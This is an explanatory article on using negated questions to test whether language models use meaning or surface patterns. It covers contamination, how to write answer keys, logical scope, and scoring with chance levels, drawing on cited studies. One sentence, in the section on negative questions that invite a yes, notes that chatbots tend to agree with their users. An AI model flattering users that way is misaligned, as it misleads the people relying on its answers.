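# Negated questions as a test of whether language models understand content or match surface patterns

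## What negating a question is meant to show about a model

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A negated-question test examines whether a model's answer depends on the meaning of the question. The tester takes a question the model answers correctly, adds a negation that changes the correct answer, and checks whether the model's answer changes too.

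For example, the antibiotic amoxicillin is a standard treatment for strep throat. The original question could be "Is it true that amoxicillin can treat strep throat?" and the negated version "Is it true that amoxicillin cannot treat strep throat?"

| | Original question ("can treat") | Negated variant ("cannot treat") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | Yes | No |
| Model that uses the content | Yes | No |
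| Model that matches surface patterns | Yes | Yes |

In *Reliable and diverse evaluation of LLM medical knowledge mastery*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built test items on this pattern from databases of medical facts. Where "Drug A may treat disease B" is true, they label "Drug A cannot treat disease B" false. Starting a question with "Is it true that" keeps the expected answer clear, while a bare "Can't amoxicillin treat strep throat?" would not. Setting the answer key (the answer or answers that count as correct) requires separate rules.

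### From a repeated answer to a conclusion

The two questions differ by three letters. Surface pattern matching means answering from familiar wording or word associations without using the meaning of the question as a whole. Both questions contain "amoxicillin", "treat" and "strep throat", so a model that works this way gives the answer associated with those words, yes, both times. The correct answer to the second question is no. The original question alone can't distinguish this model from one that uses the question's meaning, since both answer yes.

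If a model's answer depends only on the words that the two questions share, it will give the same answer to both. But giving the same answer does not prove that the model relied on those words, because other faults can have the same effect. For example, a model that agrees with everything would also answer yes to both questions.

### How a text predictor could come to ignore "not"

Training shows the model a passage with a word hidden, has it predict the word, and adjusts its internal numbers so that the right word becomes a little more probable next time. The model can learn to use any cue that improves its predictions. Amoxicillin and strep throat appear together on many web pages, nearly all of which recommend the drug for the disease, and hardly anyone writes that amoxicillin cannot treat strep throat. A model can predict such text very well from the link between the drug and the disease,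 and ignoring the occasional "not" makes its predictions only slightly worse. Later training on instructions and good answers changes a model's behaviour a great deal, but that training starts from these associations.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, showed how strongly a model can come to rely on such cues. They gave three sizes of OLMo-2, an openly available model, extra training on statements that link pairs of names, with a fixed sentence shape for each kind of fact. When they then replaced key words with their opposites, the models still produced the name paired in training 90 to 93% of the time, about as often as with synonyms. With random words in the same grammatical slots, the rate fell to 13 to 24%, though a model still answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" Because the training data had the flaw built in,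 the experiment shows that models can learn this reliance on sentence shape but gives little evidence of how often they do. Shaib and colleagues also found signs of it in models they had not retrained, including GPT-4o.

### What contamination adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. Many benchmarks are public, including MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Contamination occurs when benchmark questions or their answers appear in a model's training data.

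Leakage of test questions into a model can be extensive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model without instruction training. Given five solved examples and one test question, the model answered the question and then wrote out the next ones in the test set, in order, with their options and correct answers, none of which had been in its input. By this check, 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, had leaked into the model. The same check found no leaked OpenBookQA questions in DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

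The evidence is less direct for medical exam questions. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options and had them reconstruct the hidden question. The best two models reconstructed about a quarter of 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar benchmarks. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that this is not a measured rate of memorisation, because a model can sometimes work out a question from distinctive options. They also found that a model could not reconstruct most of the questions it answered correctly. Removing exact copies from the training data would not rule out contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also counts paraphrases, discussions and fragments of solutions as contamination, because they can lead a model to the answer just as well.

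Recalling a stored question along with its answer is an extreme form of surface pattern matching. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as near-exact retrieval of text seen before, which typically survives only small changes in wording. Adding "not" is such a change, so the negated question may be close enough to the stored one to bring back the stored answer, which is now wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) predicts that small edits that alter the meaning should leave a memorised answer largely unchanged, while a paraphrase that keeps the meaning may make the model fail.

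Similar behavior has appeared in coding tasks. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Schaeffer and Räuker report that the model Kimi K3.1 stated rules that exist only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the original rule. Still, a model can memorize a test question without using it. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers deliberately added test items to training data. Larger models exploited the memorized items more, as did models that had seen the items more often.

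### Where the test came from

The sentences behind the first well-known result come from a 1983 study by the psychologist Ira Fischler and colleagues, who recorded the brain activity of people reading simple statements about categories. They measured the N400, an electrical response that arises about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits what came before. After "A robin is not a", the N400 still indicated a better fit for "bird" than for "tree", although "bird" makes the sentence false. People get such sentences right when they have time to think, but this fast response followed the association between the nouns.

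In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) gave the same kind of sentence to BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. Ettinger used Fischler's list of 18 subject nouns and 9 categories, with one substitution, to make 72 short sentences. Each sentence either included or omitted "not" and had either a matching or a mismatching ending. Nearly any noun can truthfully follow "A robin is not a", so for the negated sentences Ettinger compared how probable BERT made two given endings, such as "bird" and "tree", rather than scoring its free guesses.

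Both sizes of BERT preferred the true ending in 100% of the affirmative sentences and 0% of the negated ones. A missing link between robins and birds doesn't explain the failures on negated sentences, because the right category was among BERT's top five guesses for every affirmative sentence.

The set is small, and few people would ever have reason to write some of its sentences, such as that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger therefore added 16 items from a 2008 study by Nieuwland and Kuperberg, some of which sound more natural, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger BERT preferred the true ending for all of the natural negated sentences and none of the less natural ones. Ettinger's explanation is that statements like the natural ones are probably more common in the training data. If that is right, familiar wording explains the successes as well as the failures.

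Kassner and Schütze (2019) worked on a much larger scale in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They inserted negations by hand into the templates and questions of LAMA, an existing collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, which gave 42,867 negated sentences. For example, "The theory of relativity was developed by ___" became "The theory of relativity was not developed by ___". They gave both versions to five models, including two sizes of BERT, and compared the ranked lists of words that each model predicted for the blank.

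The lists of answers with and without negation were very similar, with rank correlations mostly above 0.85. On the two largest groups of facts, BERT-large kept the same top answer in 45% and 54% of cases, and a version of ELMo, an older model, did so in 89% and 81%. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave it a slightly higher probability after "cannot". Some answers did change, such as when BERT-large answered "Toyota" when asked who owns Lexus and "Ferrari" when asked who does not.

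Kassner and Schütze's percentages count every repeated answer, whether or not the original answer was right. If a model gives the same wrong birthplace both times, its negated statement is true, so the repetition is no evidence that it mishandles "not". A changed answer can also be weak evidence that a model understands negation. BERT-large repeated its answer only 0.3% of the time for birth dates, but Kassner and Schütze note that the predictions there were often nonsense.

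The researchers suspected that the models did badly because negated sentences are rare in training text, but their follow-up experiment suggests that rarity cannot fully explain the result. They trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, built so that "x is good" implied "x is not bad". The model reproduced about 90% of the sentences it had seen, positive and negative alike, but got only about 20% right when it had to infer the missing counterpart of a sentence. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it classified new ones perfectly. So the architecture could handle the distinction, but the model had not learned it from predicting hidden words.

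A companion test gave similar evidence. Adding the word "Talk?" before "Birds can ___" changed BERT-large's answer from "fly" to "talk". Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models' success on such facts came more from "relatively shallow pattern matching" than from recalled knowledge and inference.

The test soon moved from fill-in-the-blank sentences to whole questions. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) changed "Who was the Norse leader" to "Who wasn't the Norse leader" and negated questions the same way in five sets of reading questions. BERT is long out of date, but newer models show the same failure. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Depending on the model, they repeated the original answer in 37 to 71% of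 the cases they had first answered correctly.

### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

Comparing a question with its negation is one use of minimal pairs. In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in a single sound and mean different things, like "bat" and "pat". The pair shows that the difference between the two sounds matters in that language. In model testing, a minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, here the negation.

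Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea from pairs to small groups. They started from the problem that test questions contain accidental clues. In one well-known dataset, where a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the answer is yes, so a model can get some answers right just by spotting them. More questions from the same source would contain the same clues, so Gardner and colleagues had experts edit existing test items slightly, leaving such clues in place while changing the correct answer. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

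In one of their items, the model must decide whether a remark about school uniforms and social division supports or opposes a claim. Changing the claim from "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school" changes the correct answer from "against" to "for". The edit doesn't add the word "not", but it follows the same logic as the amoxicillin pair. An adversarial example instead alters the input so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same.

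Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets and ran a strong model of the time on each. Every score fell, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, accuracy fell from 86.1% to 71.1%, and the model got every item right in only 59% of the sets. To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered a sample from four datasets themselves, leaving out items they had written. Their scores dropped by 0.4 to 6.8 points, less than half the model's drop on each dataset, so added difficulty may explain some of the models' losses but not most of them.

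Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only "negative predictive power". A failure proves that something is wrong with the model near that item, but a pass does not rule out problems, because nobody can write every possible edit. For example, a model that answers no whenever a question contains "not", and yes otherwise, gets both amoxicillin questions right without knowing anything about amoxicillin.

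### Three explanations for the same two answers

When a model answers yes to both amoxicillin questions, people who report the result tend to draw one of three conclusions, often without noticing that they have chosen among them.

A model that fails on a negated question may not have processed the negation. It may know what amoxicillin does but respond to "cannot" as it would to "can". Ettinger drew this conclusion about BERT, and the results on affirmative sentences support it well. In newer models, the negation may have an effect even when the answer is wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models favoured the right word over the wrong one in only 45 to 58% of cases, but the negation moved the probabilities in the right direction in 95 to 98%, though not always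 far enough to make the right word more likely. A model might also notice an edit and dismiss it as a typing error. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) considers this possibility for slightly altered school problems. Telling the models that the problem contained no mistakes helped somewhat, but most of the difficulty remained.

The model may also not know the fact. Using only questions that it answers correctly is meant to exclude this, but the filter is weak for yes/no questions. A model that guesses at random gets half the original questions right and gives the same answer to the negated version of half of those, so a quarter of all its pairs look as if it knew the fact but missed the "not". The share can be much higher for a model that tends to answer yes, if yes is the correct answer to most of the original questions.

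The model may also have memorised the original item and repeated the stored answer because the variant was so similar. *LastingBench* (2025) interprets its results this way. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of questions from HotpotQA, a public set of reading questions, after they were rewritten to contradict the originals. Memorisation is a reasonable guess because the benchmark is public, but a model that had never seen HotpotQA could have produced the same result if it gave too little weight to the changed words.

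More than one explanation can apply at once, since a model that has memorised an answer relies less on the rest of the question. The explanations have different practical consequences. A model that ignores negations is dangerous to use with any patient record that contains the words "no history of", however much medicine it knows. A gap in its knowledge of antibiotics is a narrower fault. If the model has memorised the item, its score on the original questions may be too high. Because the two yeses look the same in every case, telling the explanations apart takes further evidence, such as the model's answers to newly written questions or to the same fact in several different wordings.

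## Writing a negated question and finding its correct answer

A wrong answer key can ruin a negated-question test, because a model that understood the question then gets the same mark as one that ignored the "not". Working out the new correct answer is harder than adding the negation, since the answer doesn't always change in the way the writer expects, and in some formats one correct answer becomes several. The table gives examples of the common formats, with the correct key for a well-made item.

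| Format | General example | Medical example | Answer key for the negated variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no question | Is it false that a robin is a bird? | Is it false that amoxicillin can treat strep throat? | The opposite of the original answer |
| True/false statement | A robin is not a bird. | Amoxicillin cannot treat strep throat. | The opposite of the original label |
| Multiple choice, one answer | Which is NOT a city in Spain: Madrid, Seville, Valencia or Lisbon? | Which is NOT an antibiotic: amoxicillin, azithromycin, doxycycline or ibuprofen? | The one option that doesn't fit (Lisbon, ibuprofen) |
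| Multiple choice, all incorrect options | Select every city that is not the capital of Spain: Madrid, Paris, Rome, Lisbon. | Select every drug that is not an antibiotic: amoxicillin, ibuprofen, metformin, insulin. | Every option except the original answer |
| Open question | What is not the capital of Spain? | Which drug is not an antibiotic? | Anything of the right kind that would be wrong for the original |

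### Yes/no questions and true/false statements

If a yes/no question has a definite answer, asking whether the same claim is false reverses that answer. The answer to "Is a robin a bird?" is yes, so the answer to "Is it false that a robin is a bird?" is no.

Contractions such as "isn't" are riskier. *GEMeX-RMCoT* (2025) includes questions about medical images, such as "Is the heart size abnormal in this CXR?" (CXR means chest X-ray). To test how models handle rewording, the researchers change "is" to "isn't" or "abnormal" to "normal", and adjust the answer accordingly. Changing "abnormal" to "normal" reverses the correct answer, since a heart size is one or the other. But if the X-ray shows an enlarged heart and someone asks "Isn't the heart size abnormal?", most English speakers will say "yes", meaning that it is abnormal. If the answer key has been changed to "no", that ordinary answer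 is marked wrong.

True/false statements avoid the problem because "true" and "false" refer to the sentence as written. The amoxicillin pair follows the medical statements of Zhou and colleagues, who write eight statements for each fact. They start with a sentence like "Drug A might treat disease B", reverse it ("Disease B may be treated by drug A"), apply each version to a patient, and negate all four.

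Zhou and colleagues also add an equal number of false pairings, such as a drug with a disease it doesn't treat, for which the negated statement is true. A model that answers "false" whenever a statement contains "not" gets all of these wrong. Anyone who copies this method should check that each pairing is really false, since a database may not list a drug's less common uses.

### Multiple-choice questions

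Questions in most multiple-choice benchmarks have one correct option and several wrong ones. For example, "Which of these is the capital of Spain?" might have the options Madrid, Paris, Rome and Lisbon. Inserting "not" makes the other three options correct instead. In general, if *k* of *n* options are correct for the original question, *n* − *k* are correct for the negated variant. Both versions can have exactly one correct answer only when there are two options.

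Researchers have used negated questions that allow several valid answers but ask for only one. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023) reprints a template that lists options A to D with the instructions "choose the incorrect answer" and "only give one answer for each question". If only one option is right, the other three all satisfy the first instruction, and an answer key that lists just one of them marks two valid answers as wrong.

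Exam writers avoid the problem by choosing options to suit the negative wording. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reprints an example from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions. The question is about Kiesselbach's plexus, the network of arteries in the nose where most nosebleeds start, and candidates must pick the artery that is "not a branch of external carotid artery". Three of the four options are branches, so the anterior ethmoidal artery is the only correct answer. Without the "not", the question would have three correct answers. A tester who wants both versions needs new options for one of them, and then the pair differs in more than the negation.

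Cutting the answer options to two keeps the original and negated questions a minimal pair. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues did this in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023) for NeQA, a set of 1,718 negated questions. One source question was "Pushing on a pedal is an example of", with the answer "force". They changed "is" to "isn't", kept "force" as the wrong option and made "speed", originally a wrong option, the correct one. Other questions have the negation on a different kind of verb ("does not cause"), before a conjunction ("not because"), in a prefix ("unable") or in an added instruction to choose the wrong answer. They then checked and edited the questions by hand. The drawback of two options is that a guess is right half the time.

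Another fix is to keep all the options and accept any of the wrong ones. *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?* (Jang, Ye and Seo, 2022) negated the instruction, changing "Generate the correct answer to the following question" to "Generate the incorrect answer to the following question", and counted several options as correct when a question had more than two. This answer key is logically sound but lenient, because a random guess among four options is right three times out of four.

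The strictest fix is to ask for all the options that were wrong in the original question. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes a test built on MedQA questions that the tested model has already answered correctly. OpenAI's o3 rewrites each question, for example from "best follow-up medication" to "not best follow-up medication(s)", and the tested model gets no credit unless it names every option except the original answer.

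A model is unlikely to get the full list by luck, but its failures are harder to interpret. Leaving out one drug may reflect uncertainty about that drug rather than a missed "not", so the test should record which options the model chose. A model that names only the original answer has probably ignored the negation, while one that names two of the three options that were wrong in the original question has probably taken it into account.

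### Open questions

Almost anything truthfully answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", just as almost anything truthfully completes "A robin is not a". Yoon and colleagues, who wrote questions of this kind, therefore don't list correct answers. They use a judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check whether the answers to the original and negated questions mean the same thing. If the answers differ, they use the judge to check whether the new one is the right kind of thing, here a city, regardless of whether it is factually correct. Three of the researchers also marked a sample by hand, and the judge agreed with their majority on 98% of decisions about whether the answer was repeated and 85% of decisions about whether it was the right kind of thing.

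A model can change its answer when a question is negated and still be wrong. Suppose it names amoxicillin as a drug that treats strep throat and then, asked for one that doesn't, names penicillin, which also treats it. The answer key has to exclude every correct answer to the original question, including those the model didn't give. For one of their sources, a set of questions about invented people, Yoon and colleagues kept only questions with exactly one correct answer for this reason.

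Some testers instead compare the probabilities a model gives particular words, so their results could depend on which words they pick. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou and colleagues checked this by pairing each prompt with several right and several wrong words and averaging the model's scores for each group. Accuracy on negated prompts typically changed by no more than about six percentage points, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

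### Where the answer fails to flip

An answer is certain to flip only if the two claims are contradictories, meaning that exactly one of them is true in every possible case. Many apparent negations are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. "The soup is hot" and "the soup is cold" are contraries, because soup can be lukewarm. In one of the templates that Zhou and colleagues use for common symptoms, patients with a disease are "very likely" to have the symptom, and in its negated counterpart they are "unlikely" to have it. If half the patients have the symptom, both statements are false.

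Statements with words like "may" are hard to negate because their meaning depends on the scope of negation, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. "The drug may treat the disease" means that it is possible that the drug treats the disease. "The drug cannot treat the disease" means that this is impossible, so it contradicts the first statement. But "the drug may not treat the disease" usually means that it is possible that the drug does not treat the disease, which is compatible with the first statement. Both "may" and "may not" are true of a drug that works in some patients and fails in others.

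| Original claim | Attempted negation | Can both be true? | Can both be false? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug can treat the disease | The drug cannot treat the disease | No | No |
| Patients are very likely to have a fever | Patients are unlikely to have a fever | No | Yes |
| The drug may treat the disease | The drug may not treat the disease | Yes | No |

Only the first row gives a reliable flip.

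The negation must also apply to the right verb. In a question about who influenced the field in which somebody works, it should negate "influenced" rather than "works". Yoon and colleagues use grammatical analysis to find the verb that connects the question to its answer. When the negated question needs "did not influence", they change the original to "did influence" so that the two differ only in "not". The choice of negative word also matters. Kolkata is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of India?" but a doubtful one to "What is never the capital of India?", because it was the capital until 1911.

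Generic statements describe a kind of thing without specifying how many of its members they cover. "Patients with strep throat have a fever" is acceptable as a rule of thumb, although some patients have none. "Patients with strep throat do not have a fever" is true of some patients and false of others. The NeQA item "Child does not want?" has "marriage" as the correct answer and "love" as the wrong one, but this is right only if the question is about typical children. Stating the quantity makes the answer clear. "All patients with strep throat have a fever" is false, and "Not all patients with strep throat have a fever" is true. However, "All patients with strep throat do not have a fever" is ambiguous, because it can mean either that none of them do or that some don't.

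Questions that ask for the best answer are common in medical exams and awkward to negate. If one treatment is best, then logically each of the others is "not the best". But a doctor who reads "Which is not the best treatment?" may take it as asking for the harmful or the worst option. Changing the options doesn't help much, because "best" means the best of the options given. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) illustrates this with a related edit, in which the tester replaces the correct option with "none of the above". If a question asks which size of cannula (a thin tube for a vein) to use and offers gauges 18, 20, 22 and 24, removing the right size makes the next one the logical choice. Asking for the chemical symbol for gold is safer, because no other symbol becomes right when "Au" is removed.

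Some questions assume something, and negating the question does not remove the assumption. "Has the patient stopped smoking?" and "Has the patient not stopped smoking?" both assume that the patient used to smoke. If the patient never smoked, neither yes nor no is a good answer to either question. One way to fix this is to state the assumption as part of the claim, as in "Is it true that the patient used to smoke and has stopped?"

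Finally, the original question may already contain a negation. Adding a second one usually restores the answer the question would have with none. The existing negation is easy to miss when it is part of the meaning of a word like "except", "lacks" or "contraindicated". Two negatives don't always cancel out, though. A "not uncommon" side effect may be less frequent than a "common" one, because a side effect can be neither common nor uncommon.

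### Why "Is it not probable that...?" can invite a yes

People often phrase a question negatively when they already believe the positive answer. Someone who says "Isn't it cold in here?" usually wants agreement, and yes means that it is cold. "Is it not probable that the train will be late?" can work the same way, in which case yes means that lateness is probable. If the question is read neutrally, yes means that lateness is improbable. Chatbots have a known tendency to agree with their users, which may make them more likely to answer yes.

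*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) measures how much such wording matters. Probability operators are words like "probably", "might" and "must". Each prompt states one or more premises, such as "Savir must be at the party", and then asks a yes/no question, such as whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is yes. The negated variant asks whether that conclusion is false, so the correct answer is no. Some prompts contain invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably", and for these the correct answers are reversed.

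The researchers generated 14,320 prompts from fifteen templates, varying the names, the activity and the wording of the question, and gave them to 29 models. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where possible and scored the first word of the answer, so the results are for immediate answers. The table shows accuracy for all models together.

| Affirmative wording | Accuracy | Negated wording | Accuracy |
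| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it true that...? | 71.0% | Is it false that...? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that...? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that...? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that...? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that...? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that...? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that...? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that...? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that...? | 29.2% |

To isolate the effect of "not", Hasan and colleagues also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in questions with the same content and correct answer. Accuracy was 52.3% with the negative adjectives and 33.6% with "not". The gap was largest for Google's Gemma 4 12B, whose accuracy fell from 77.6% to 13.7%. Four of the 29 models, all small, did slightly better with "not".

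An accuracy of 13.7% on yes/no questions is far worse than guessing, which suggests that the model consistently interpreted the questions differently from the answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers support this, since it said yes to 23.5% of the questions with a negative adjective and 84.5% of those with "not". If yes to "Is it not correct that...?" means "it is correct", the key for the "not" questions should be reversed. Sonnet's accuracy on them would then be 82.5% instead of 17.5%, slightly higher than its 78.5% with the negative adjectives. For Sonnet, at least, the gap may come more from how it reads negative questions than from its logic.

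The invitation to agree can't be the whole explanation, because "Is it not probable that...?" also uses "not" to invite agreement, and models did about as well on it as on the negative adjectives. Hasan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "not" inside the phrase that introduces the conclusion, as in "Does it not follow". They didn't test people on the same questions, so nobody knows how many would choose the answer in the key.

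Some of the expected answers are doubtful for a different reason. Given that Savir might be at the party, Hasan and colleagues expect "no" when they ask whether it is true that Savir will probably be there, and "yes" when they ask whether it is false. It doesn't follow from "might" that Savir will probably be there, but "might" doesn't rule it out either. A premise can fail to establish a conclusion without making it false. This flaw can't explain the gap between "incorrect" and "not correct", because both wordings have the same expected answer.

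It also has little effect on another finding by Hasan and colleagues, that most models lean towards yes or towards no whatever the question. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where yes was correct or on questions where no was correct, whichever was lower. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50%. On the affirmative questions alone, 10 did, so negation is not the main source of the bias.

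The questions in the amoxicillin pair open with "Is it true that", which avoids the invitation. The "not" is then inside the claim, so yes can only mean that the claim is true.

### A test in which only the negation varies

The Self-Contained Negation Test controls the wording much more strictly. Kletz, Amsili and Candito (2024) introduced it in *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* after finding flaws in an earlier test by Reto Gubelmann and Siegfried Handschuh. In that test, a model read that Jessica "doesn't like to sail" and then filled in the blank in "she does like to ___". Answering "sail" would contradict the first sentence, so the model needs no knowledge of the world to rule it out. However, the affirmative and negative versions differed in more than the negation. When Kletz and colleagues repeated the experiment, the larger BERT model filled in the contradictory verb in 3% of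 the negative items worded "likes to" and in 96% of those worded "really does like to".

Each item in their own test is a pair of sentences, such as "Jessica is a dancer who likes to smoke. She is happy to ___", and they negate either sentence, both or neither. They keep only the items for which the model repeats the verb (here, "smoke") when neither sentence is negated. Repetition therefore starts at 100%, and each drop in the table is the percentage of items in which the model no longer repeats the verb after they add a negation.

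| First sentence | Second sentence | Does repeating the verb make sense? | Drop, BERT-large | Drop, RoBERTa-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| likes to smoke | is happy to | Yes | 0 (by selection) | 0 (by selection) |
| likes to smoke | isn't happy to | No | 44.7 | 64.7 |
| doesn't like to smoke | is happy to | No | 16.5 | 82.8 |
| doesn't like to smoke | isn't happy to | Yes | 9.7 | 43.5 |
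| likes to smoke | is very happy to | Yes | 42.9 | 26.0 |

The row with "very" is a control, because that word doesn't change which verbs make sense. Without it, BERT-large's drop of 44.7 after "isn't" would suggest that the model has some understanding of negation. But "very" causes a drop of 42.9, so almost any added word might have had the same effect. For RoBERTa-large, a similar model from Facebook, the drop is much larger after a single negation than after "very". Its drop of 43.5 when both sentences are negative is less impressive, because repeating the verb is natural there.

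Kletz and colleagues also checked that the models took "she" to be Jessica. When they named a different woman in the second sentence, so that Jessica's dislike of smoking no longer ruled anything out, RoBERTa-large's drop after a negated first sentence was only 1.9. With the same name in both sentences, the drop was 64.1.

The test works only for models that fill in blanks, and Kletz and colleagues think a version for chatbots would need a complete redesign. But a tester can easily borrow the control by pairing each negated question with a variant that has a harmless extra word in place of the negation, such as "Is it true that amoxicillin can often treat strep throat?", and checking whether that changes the answer too.

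### Checking an item before using it

An item is ready for use when it passes four checks:

1. The negated variant is grammatical.
2. It has a single meaning, so that two careful readers would agree on what it negates.
3. It negates the whole of the original claim and changes nothing else.
4. An expert in the subject, working without sight of the proposed key, arrives at the same answer.

Yoon and colleagues applied the first three checks to 126,756 pairs, again with GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge, and rejected 17.13% of them. Grammar was a problem in under 1% of pairs and ambiguity in about 5%. In 16.9%, the negation did not cover the whole original claim. Of those failures, 84% involved "never", mostly because the word adds a meaning about time.

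People found the third check hard as well. Three of the researchers judged 240 items independently, and all three agreed on this check for 77% of them, compared with about 99% for grammar and for ambiguity. Luna's judgment matched the majority's on 85%. Luna was also one of the models being tested, and it repeated its original answer to about half the negated questions, so anyone who uses a model for checking should have people review a sample.

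For medical items, the expert's check is essential. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a study in which Suhana Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinical expert then reviewed every question and found that the new option was the only correct answer in just 68. This edit differs from adding a "not", but it carries the same risk, because the new option is correct only if every remaining option is definitely wrong.

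Two templates that Zhou and colleagues wrote in consultation with clinicians show how a faulty item can arise. Both come from the database fact that a drug may treat a disease. With amoxicillin and strep throat filled in, the original is "If a patient suffers from strep throat, he/she should take amoxicillin", with the label true. Its negated counterpart is "A patient that suffers from strep throat has no need to take amoxicillin", with the label false. (In the actual test, a language model rewords such sentences before use.)

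The grammar is good enough. The meaning is less clear, since "a patient" could mean some patient or every patient. The third check fails because "should take" and "has no need to take" are contraries. A patient who can take either penicillin or amoxicillin needs one of them but doesn't need amoxicillin in particular. A doctor could therefore call the negated statement true, and a model that did so for the same reason would be marked wrong and appear to have missed the negation.

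The problem arose because the templates turned a fact about what a drug can do into advice about what a patient should do. Asking whether amoxicillin "can treat" or "cannot treat" strep throat returns to the fact, and the answers are yes and no. Both questions are grammatical, "cannot" has only one reading here, and the questions differ only in the negation. A doctor would confirm the answers, which hold even if a patient is allergic to amoxicillin, because "can treat" doesn't mean "suits everyone". A second pair asks the same about metformin, a diabetes drug that does nothing for strep throat. Its answers are no and yes, so a model that answers no to every question containing "not" would get the negated one wrong.

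## Scoring pairs of original and negated questions

A model can get both questions in a pair right, only the original, only the negated variant, or neither. Testers compute the usual scores from those four counts. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of yes/no questions with these results:

| | Negated variant right | Negated variant wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original right | 56 | 34 | 90 |
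| Original wrong | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Let *B* be the number of pairs with both answers right (56), *O* the number with only the original right (34), *V* the number with only the negated variant right (4), *W* the number with both wrong (6), and *N* the total.

| Score | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on original questions | (*B* + *O*) / *N* | 90% |
| Accuracy on negated variants | (*B* + *V*) / *N* | 60% |
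| Answer-change rate | correct originals whose answer changes / (*B* + *O*) | 56/90 = 62% |
| Pair accuracy | *B* / *N* | 56% |
| Consistency regardless of correctness | pairs whose two answers are compatible / *N* | 62% |

In a yes/no test, a model that answers the original question correctly and changes its answer for the negated variant gets both right. The answer-change rate is therefore *B* / (*B* + *O*), where *B* counts the pairs with both answers correct and *O* those with only the original correct. Consistency is (*B* + *W*) / *N*, where *W* counts the pairs with both answers wrong and *N* counts all pairs, because the two answers are still opposite when both are wrong. With more than two possible answers, these formulas don't hold, and the tester has to compare the model's two answers directly.

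A model is inconsistent when it accepts both a claim and its negation. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. Consistency does not measure whether the model's answers are correct. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which compares answers to the same question in different forms, argues that consistent errors are better evidence of a single underlying belief than consistent successes, because a model is unlikely to have learned the same error twice. The argument is weaker for yes/no pairs, where random guessing produces opposite answers half the time.

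Both kinds of score can also be used with more than two versions of a question. Zhou and colleagues count a medical fact as mastered only if the model judges all eight statements about it correctly. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy and consistency across seven versions of each exam question.

### What guessing would score

The chance level depends on the format and on the answer key. The table assumes a model that guesses afresh each time.

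| Format and key for the negated variant | Original | Negated | Answer-change rate | Pair accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Four options, any of the three wrong ones accepted | 25% | 75% | 75% | 18.75% | 75% |
| Four options, all three wrong ones required | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 25% |

The last row assumes that the guesser always names exactly three options. If it tossed a coin for each option instead, it would pick the right set only one time in sixteen.

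The second row is the easiest to misread. A score of 70% on the negated variants is below chance, and a model that guesses on every question appears to improve by 50 points when the tester adds "not". Accuracies on the two halves are directly comparable only when both have the same chance level.

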